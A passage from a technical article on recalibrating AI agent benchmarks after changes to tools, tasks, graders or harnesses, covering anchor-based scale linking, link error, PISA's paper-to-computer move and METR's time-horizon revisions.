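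Checking whether individual questions have changed takes repeated attempts at each one. For Llama, comparing one answer per question missed 42% of the questions that the index identified as changed. A quarter of the questions flagged by the single-answer comparison had not reliably changed. Cacioli tested small models without tools, so the figures may differ for large agents.

### Added, altered and removed tools

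In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to agents when their tools change. They built ProEvolve, a program that alters a simulated environment one step at a time and keeps its tools and data consistent with each other. Starting from an online shop, it produced 50 series of versions. The first change in each series adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a tool that lists a customer's purchases in one call, and the third removes tools.

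| Average share of task steps completed | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 scored 0.21 higher in the shop with shortcuts than in the original shop, while Qwen scored 0.13 lower. Qwen had the highest score in the original shop, GPT-5 had the highest with shortcuts, and DeepSeek narrowly had the highest when tools were removed. Removing tools also increased GPT-5's tool calls from 8 to 21 per task, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

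A single shift for all models clearly doesn't describe these results. But ProEvolve creates new tasks for every version, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. Li and colleagues describe the comparisons as estimates of the effect of a change in the environment, but supporting that claim would require running the same tasks before and after the change.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal of each task the same across versions. One part of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Evo, contains 352 altered versions of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, usually four per task. In one example, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the versions differ in how it must deploy the page, where the page belongs, and which permissions and branch rules apply. About half of the altered versions change the format of inputs and outputs or the way programs communicate, another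 10.5% change commands or programming interfaces, and 8% change software dependencies or the available toolchain.

Eight models in the Terminus-2 harness passed 43.6% of individual task versions on average, but they passed every version of only 21.5% of tasks. So roughly half of their successes were on tasks where they also failed at least one version. GPT-5.5 passed more individual versions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8% to 53.8%) but passed every version of fewer tasks (31.8% to 39.3%).

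These gaps don't measure the effect of the changes, because an agent can fail one version of a task by chance. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of five versions would pass all five only 33% of the time. The main results also average over versions, so they don't show whether the altered tasks are harder than the originals. To find out, an evaluator could run the same agents several times on an original task from the benchmark and on each of its altered versions, then estimate δ for each type of change.

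An agent's memory can also affect such a comparison. In the ProEvolve experiments, records from earlier versions of the environment often reduced the number of tool calls but also lowered success, probably because they described tools that had changed. An agent that remembers the old environment is a different test-taker from one that starts fresh, so before each run the evaluator should either clear the agent's memory or restore it from a saved copy.

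### Live websites, permissions and graders

A task that depends on a live website can change without anyone editing the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes a task from the benchmark's first version that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its protection against automated access, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Re-estimating the task's difficulty would help only until the next change. If the task still makes sense with a saved copy of the site, it is better to use one and calibrate the task once.

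When permissions change, the evaluator only has to rerun the tasks that are affected but still possible, because impossible tasks don't need new difficulty estimates.

Changing the grader is deceptively risky when the grader is itself a language model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score the same research proposals. They found three kinds of change:

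| Models | What changed | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The new judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

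Even for Qwen, adjusting the scores corrected the average but explained less than 8% of the differences on individual proposals. An evaluator with saved runs should therefore regrade them all with the new judge. Zhang and Yang recommend first making about 200 test calls on known examples to find out which kind of change has occurred. They set the thresholds for this test after seeing some of the data, then tried it on two more pairs of judges. Both times, the result indicated that the scores should be adjusted. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the adjustment reduced the share of proposals that the two judges put on different sides of the score threshold from 33% to 19%. They did not make the adjustment for the other pair.

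An evaluator may also see scores change without knowing whether the agent or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded examples. A change in the agent can't affect those examples, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

### A decision table

| Change | First response | Re-estimate difficulties if |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Run it and estimate its ability | Its results suggest leaks, new shortcuts or a broken task |
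| Edited documentation | Keep the results | Agents could read the edited text and now do better or worse on some tasks |
| Removed task | Delete it and recalculate abilities | Not needed for the remaining tasks |
| Rewritten task | Rerun it as a new task | Always |
| New grader | Regrade all saved runs | Results changed more on some tasks than on others |
| Pinned dependency | Keep runs that used the pinned version and rerun the rest | The pinned version differs from the one used in calibration |
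| New limits on time or memory | Rerun a sample, including tasks that often reached the old limit | Some tasks gained more than others |
| Renamed tool or altered interface | Rerun a sample of tasks with and without the tool | Tasks that use the tool shifted and the others did not |
| New permissions | Check which tasks are still possible and rerun those affected | Possible tasks became harder or easier |
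| Changed website | Replace it with a saved copy and rerun | The copy differs from the site used in calibration |

### A procedure for uncertain cases

Often an evaluator can't tell from a description of the change whether it matters. A small experiment can help:

1. Classify the change and list the tasks it could affect.
2. Decide how large a shift would be acceptable, before looking at any results.
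3. Choose a small anchor set with tasks from inside and outside that list, and run the same frozen agents on it under the old and new conditions.
4. Compare the shift in each group with the tolerance.
5. Keep the bank, repair the fault or recalibrate.

The anchor tasks should resemble the rest of the bank. Zhang and Yang's Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially built set of examples but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary ones. The agents have to stay exactly the same, and a model that runs on a company's servers may change without notice, so some should use open-weight models that the evaluator can store. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of this kind after any change to the model's provider, version, numerical precision or sampling settings, and returning to the old set-up if reliability drops noticeably.

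| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Both groups stay within the tolerance | Keep the results and the difficulties |
| Both groups shift by a similar amount | Keep the difficulties, add a shift for the condition, and rerun agents whose scores need comparing |
| Only the listed tasks shift | Repair any fault; otherwise re-estimate those tasks |
| The other tasks shift by different amounts | Look for a hidden fault, and recalibrate the whole bank if there is none |

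The evaluator has to compare groups of tasks, because a small experiment can't test single tasks reliably. In an average over the whole anchor set, gains on some tasks could also cancel out losses on others, as in Cacioli's results. If the interval around a shift extends past the tolerance, the evaluator needs more runs before deciding to keep the bank.

In an invented example, five agents attempt 20 anchor tasks four times under each condition, for 400 runs per condition. Their pass rate falls from 52% to 50%. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the change is −9 to +5 percentage points.

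Whether that is good enough depends on what the score will be used to decide. If a company requires a pass rate of 60% and its agent scored 80% before the change, it can keep the old result, because a fall of 10 points would still leave the agent above the requirement. A possible change of 10 points is too large for a leaderboard that has to separate two agents three points apart, so the leaderboard needs a larger experiment or a full rerun.

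## Recalibrating and linking the new scale to the old

When an evaluator re-estimates task difficulties after a change, the new numbers have their own zero point. To compare them with old results, the evaluator needs something that both calibrations share and that did not change. Anchor tasks can link the two scales if their difficulty stayed the same, and anchor agents can if their ability stayed the same, but a change of tools can alter both at once.

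Suppose several agents pass a set of tasks 50% of the time, then get a better browser and pass the same tasks 73% of the time. The evaluator can use the tasks as anchors and conclude that the agents became one logit more able, or use the agents as anchors and conclude that the tasks became one logit easier. Both descriptions predict the results equally well, so the evaluator can't choose between them by collecting more runs.

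Whether to hold the tasks or the agents fixed depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that wants to know how much more work its system completes with the new browser should hold the tasks fixed, so that the gain appears in the system's score. A researcher who tracks progress in language models should hold the agents fixed, so that the effect of a better browser isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

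### Why frozen weights are not enough

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be stored and never change. This makes a model look like a perfect anchor, but the ability on the scale belongs to the model working in a particular harness. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks in both and estimated their time horizons:

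| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The intervals around these figures are wide and overlap, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared success rates task by task. An evaluator using only those two models as anchors would have concluded that the tasks had become harder. Only three tasks showed a significant difference across the models, no more than expected by chance, so the move probably affected particular models more than particular tasks. When METR repeated the comparison on a newer set of tasks, both models had nearly the same time horizon in the two frameworks, so the effect may also be small.

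Anchor agents are safest to use when their conditions have not changed, as in the study by Li and colleagues, where every batch of questions came from one fixed set of results.

Running the same agents with the old and new tools shows which tasks changed most and which agents gained most. It can't show how much of the change shared by all the agents comes from a change in their ability and how much from a change in the tasks' difficulty.

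The most useful result is a group of tasks on which no agent's performance changed, because these tasks make good anchors. A new browser could in theory make the agents more able and these tasks harder by exactly the same amount, but it far more likely affected neither. The evaluator should look for anchors among tasks that don't need the browser, and will usually have to check them as a group because checking each one separately would take too many runs.

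### Linking with five anchor tasks

The simplest method is a mean shift. The evaluator subtracts the anchors' average new difficulty from their average old difficulty and adds the result to every number on the new scale. This assumes the anchors kept the same difficulty on average and that a unit is the same size on both scales, as it is if a Rasch model fits both sets of results.

| Invented difficulties | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
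|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scale | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| New scale | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| Old minus new | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.08 |

With all five anchors, the shift is 0.08, so an agent with an ability of 0.90 on the new scale has an ability of 0.98 on the old one. But the first four tasks each give a shift of about 0.4, and task 5 has become much harder than that shift would imply. Without task 5, the shift is 0.40 and the agent's ability on the old scale is 1.30. The agent's predicted chance of success on a task with an old difficulty of 1.0 is 50% if task 5 is kept as an anchor and 57% if it is dropped.

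Dropping task 5 makes sense if something specific happened to it, such as the loss of a website it depends on. The evaluator should then look for other tasks in the bank that need the same website, because their stored difficulties are probably wrong too.

Another method matches the spread of the anchors as well as their average. It converts abilities with the formula:

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

Here A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B makes the averages agree. This method is useful when the two scales may have different units, as they can when each task has its own discrimination. But it assumes that the anchors kept their relative spacing, which makes it more sensitive to a drifted task. In the example, task 5 increases the spread of the new difficulties so much that A is only 0.65, and the agent's ability on the old scale becomes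 0.78.

Methods that match response curves use the predicted chance of success rather than task difficulties. Stocking and Lord (1983) choose A and B so that, at each level of ability, an agent's expected number of passes on the anchor tasks matches as closely as possible under the old difficulties and the converted new ones. An earlier method by Haebara (1980) compares the curves one task at a time, so an error on one task cannot cancel an error on another. Both methods give less influence to a task that is far too hard for most agents, because making it even harder barely changes their chance of success.

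| Agent's ability on the old scale (invented example) | All five anchors | Without task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Mean and spread | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Stocking and Lord, shift only | 1.13 | 1.30 |

The Stocking–Lord figures assume abilities with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without task 5, the three methods give nearly the same result, so in this example the choice of anchors matters much more than the choice of method. An evaluator who isn't sure which anchors have drifted can use the median difference instead of the average. Here the median is 0.40 even with task 5 included.

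### Fixing old difficulties or fitting everything together

An evaluator can also avoid conversion, for example by fixing the anchors at their stored difficulties when fitting the new results. Abilities and the difficulties of any new tasks are then estimated directly on the old scale. This requires every anchor's difficulty to have stayed the same, while a mean shift only requires the changes in difficulty to average to zero.

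The main danger of fixing item difficulties is that the ability estimates look plausible even when those difficulties no longer apply. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 14 survey questions about digital skills from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults. It then held those difficulties fixed to score answers that a language model had written for 1,300 fictional people with matching demographics. On the computer questions, the fictional people had an average ability of 2.72 logits, compared with 0.31 for the real ones.

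The scale had stopped working, though that average doesn't show it. On 12 of the 14 questions, the model's answers were more predictable than they should be under a Rasch model. When Song and Hong estimated the difficulties from the model's own answers, the question about scanning for malware was 5.6 logits above the average difficulty for computers and 8.7 above it for mobile devices, far beyond anything in the human data. An evaluator who keeps the old difficulties fixed should therefore check how well they predict the new results.

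The other way is to fit the old and new results together in one model. An unchanged task gets one difficulty, a changed task gets a separate difficulty for each version, and each agent gets a separate ability under each condition. This method uses all the information and shows how uncertain every estimate is. But the evaluator needs the results of every old attempt, and the estimates of old abilities will change slightly each time new results are added. A task wrongly treated as unchanged can also distort the other estimates.

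| Change | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small repair | Fix the difficulties of untouched tasks and re-estimate the repaired ones | The repair also affected tasks that looked untouched |
| New tool surface | Fit both versions together, using tasks that don't need the new tools as anchors | Too few tasks are unaffected |
| Growing bank | Fix well-tested difficulties when adding tasks, and refit everything from time to time | Small errors build up between refits |

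In the earlier example of a 20-task bank, a repair made ten tasks one logit easier. Fixing the ten untouched tasks at a difficulty of 0 keeps the unchanged agent's ability at 0 and gives the repaired tasks a difficulty of −1.

### PISA's move from paper to computer

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In 2015, most participating countries moved from paper to computers. The students had not taken the earlier tests, so they couldn't serve as anchors, and the old questions might have become harder on a screen.

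The OECD had prepared for this with a field trial the year before. It randomly assigned students to answer on paper or on a computer, so the two groups should have had the same average ability. If a question was harder for the computer group, the computer was the likely cause. Questions that were about equally hard in both forms became anchors linking the 2015 results to earlier ones. The others could stay in the test, but with a separate difficulty for the computer version.

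The trial therefore used groups of equal ability to find questions of equal difficulty, and the main test used those questions to compare different groups of students. An evaluator can do the same with agents by running a few frozen agents before and after a change, choosing the tasks whose difficulty stayed the same, and using those tasks to place every other agent on the same scale.

Jerrim and colleagues (2018) examined the field trial in Germany, Ireland and Sweden and found that students scored lower on computers than on paper. The OECD's correction reduced this gap but didn't remove it. The correction was also the same for every country, so it couldn't allow for students in some countries being more used to computers. An evaluator who applies one shift to all agents takes the same risk if some models were trained with the new tool.

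### Updating a bank without refitting all past data

The Duolingo English Test adds questions so often that refitting all its past results at every update is slow and may need more memory than is available. Jewsbury and colleagues propose a method called consensus calibration, which analyses each period once and then combines the results:

1. Fit each period's answers separately.
2. Remove unreliable anchors. The procedure drops questions with unstable estimates, links the rest provisionally by mean and spread, drops the tenth that fit worst, and repeats this up to five times.
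3. Link every period to a reference period with a version of Haebara's method that limits the influence of odd anchors and gives more weight to questions with more answers.
4. Combine each question's estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones.
5. Correct for starting assumptions that step 4 has counted more than once.

A Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of difficulties instead of one. Jewsbury and colleagues repeat step 3 for 200 of these sets, and each gives a slightly different conversion. The differences show how uncertain the link is, and the final difficulties include that uncertainty.

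The last step is needed because each period's fit starts from the same prediction of the question's difficulty, based on its features. Precision, which measures the strength of evidence, is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. For example, if the prediction has a precision of 1 and the answers from each of four periods add 0.5, each period's estimate has a precision of 1.5. Adding the four gives 6, but this counts the prediction four times. Counting it once gives a precision of 3, which raises the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.58. Without this step, the evaluator would be overconfident, especially about questions with few answers.

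Jewsbury and colleagues tested the method on four quarters of results, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and compared it with a single fit to all the data. The two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 and typically differed by 0.13 units. The method's standard deviations were 6% to 9% too small on average, so it still somewhat understated the uncertainty.

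They combined separate fits instead of using each quarter's results as the starting point for the next. Carrying estimates forward assumes that every question keeps its difficulty, while linking separate fits only requires the anchors to be stable as a group.

Few evaluators of agents need the whole procedure. Even 100 agents attempting 1,000 tasks five times each would produce only 500,000 results, which an ordinary computer can fit in a single model. The method also assumes that each period has different test-takers, but evaluators often rerun the same agents on purpose. Screening anchors and repeated linking are still useful for datasets of any size.

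### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR's time horizons use a different kind of anchor. In March 2026, METR (2026) described the model behind them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The difficulties come from human working time rather than agents' results, so all versions of the test use the same unit. But two versions are fully comparable only if tasks that take people the same time are also equally hard for AI in both.

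METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, alongside its move to Inspect. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had time horizons under the first version. Five of them show how the estimates moved:

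| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. Time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so no single conversion factor could turn the old figures into the new ones. This also makes progress look faster in version 1.1. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, compared with 165 days in the first version, although the two trends use slightly different sets of models.

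The large percentage drops for GPT-4 may exaggerate how much its performance changed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Both GPT-4 estimates fall in that range, where a small change in success rate can cause a large change in the horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

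An evaluator could separate these explanations by fitting each model's old and new results on the 102 unchanged tasks alone. If GPT-4's horizon still fell, the new selection of tasks could not be the reason.

### A correction that needed no new runs

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The old calculation included a penalty on β that made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. METR did not rerun any agents, because the recorded successes and failures were still valid.

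METR applied the same calculation to all the models, so the corrected horizons can be compared with each other, but not with figures copied before the correction, including those from January in the table above. For some recent models, the correction was larger than the 11% that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from the new tasks. An evaluator should therefore store the versions of both the analysis code and the tasks with each score.

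METR also checked other choices that could have affected the results. Reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a benchmark with five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at tasks of that type. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

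### FrontierMath and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had to correct the questions themselves in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The benchmark's second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest part, from 50 problems to 43.

Scores on the original 50 Tier 4 problems and the corrected 43 don't belong in the same ranking, but very large differences between them can still be meaningful. The best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. If errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, the early score would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%. The same errors could easily reverse the order of two models a few points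 apart.

Epoch's Capabilities Index is an example of joint fitting. It combines results from many benchmarks in a model similar to an item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Each new fit can change the scores of all the other AI models, even if nobody has rerun them.

OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a difference of 0.4 corresponds to roughly ten days of progress. That is too small to matter for a long-term trend, but it could change the order of two close models if their scores came from different editions. The scores of the two fixed models can't reveal a problem with the scale, because they stay at 130 and 150 regardless of the data.

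### Models that can no longer run

An evaluator can't always rerun old agents. METR left 19 models out of version 1.1. Some were no longer available, some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness before they could use the tools.

To show progress since 2019, METR joined the old estimates for those three models to the new estimates for later ones. The joined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original. But both versions of GPT-4 had lower horizons in the new test. If the three earlier models would also have dropped, the joined series starts too high and understates the growth since then. Checking this would require running those three models on the new test.

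The best solution is to run a model on the new tasks before its developer withdraws it. METR did this with o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, using the old software. Including two or three stored open-weight models in every calibration also helps ensure that some models remain available for the next.

If a model is no longer available, the evaluator can convert its old ability to the new scale with the link from the anchor tasks. The converted score describes the model with its old tools. How well it would have used a new browser depends on an extra effect (κ) that nobody measured, so a chart should mark converted scores and show wider intervals for them.

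### Error in the link itself

A link is an estimate, and its error affects every score converted with it. For a mean shift, a rough standard error is the standard deviation of the anchors' differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. In the five-task example it is 0.32 logits, four times the estimated shift of 0.08, so the estimate provides almost no information. Without task 5 the standard error falls to 0.04. This is too low, because the evaluator removed the task after seeing that it disagreed, and four tasks can agree closely by chance.

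Running the agents more often does not remove the error in the link between the two scales. Suppose an agent's old and new abilities each have a standard error of 0.20, and the link has one of 0.15. The standard error of the change in ability is then √(0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.32. Ten times as many runs of the agent in each version would reduce this to 0.17, or to 0.09 if there were no link error. Beyond that point, adding anchor tasks would reduce the error more than adding runs.

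PISA reports this link error separately and includes it when comparing results over time. Between 2012 and 2015 it was about 4 points in science and 5 in reading, on a scale where students' scores originally had a standard deviation of 100. A country whose reading score rose by 5 points may therefore not have improved, however many students took the test.

Error in the linking shift does not affect the difference between two agents' scores if both were converted from the new scale to the old one with the same shift. It does affect comparisons between a converted score and one measured on the old scale, and it can distort a trend where the two scales join.

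An error that affects a whole series equally distorts the trend much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

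Errors also build up over successive updates. If each of four links has an independent standard error of 0.15, the combined link between the first and last scales has a standard error of 0.30. Keeping some tasks in every version lets the evaluator link the latest scale directly to the first.

### When to start a new scale

Sometimes no link is good enough, and the evaluator should start a new scale and keep the old results as a separate series. This is the better choice if a new tool affects nearly every task, if only a few anchors remain, or if tasks now test a different skill.

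A scale can also run out of hard tasks. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, only weeks after releasing it. By May, METR warned on the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Estimates near the top of such a scale can fall even when an agent's results improve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier, and there were too few long tasks to constrain it. Linking can't solve this problem, because anchors only show how two scales correspond over the range of difficulty that the anchors cover.

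Adding harder tasks of the same kind extends a scale, as long as some strong agents attempt both the old and the new tasks. A different kind of task may need a second scale. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

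Models do better on coding tasks than on tasks that need this kind of judgement, so an evaluator should check whether a single ability predicts results on both before putting them on the same scale.

An evaluator who starts a new scale should still run several agents of different ability on both versions during the changeover. METR's page similarly offers the first version and version 1.1 as separate series, with some models in both, so readers can compare a model's scores on the two scales without relying on a conversion.
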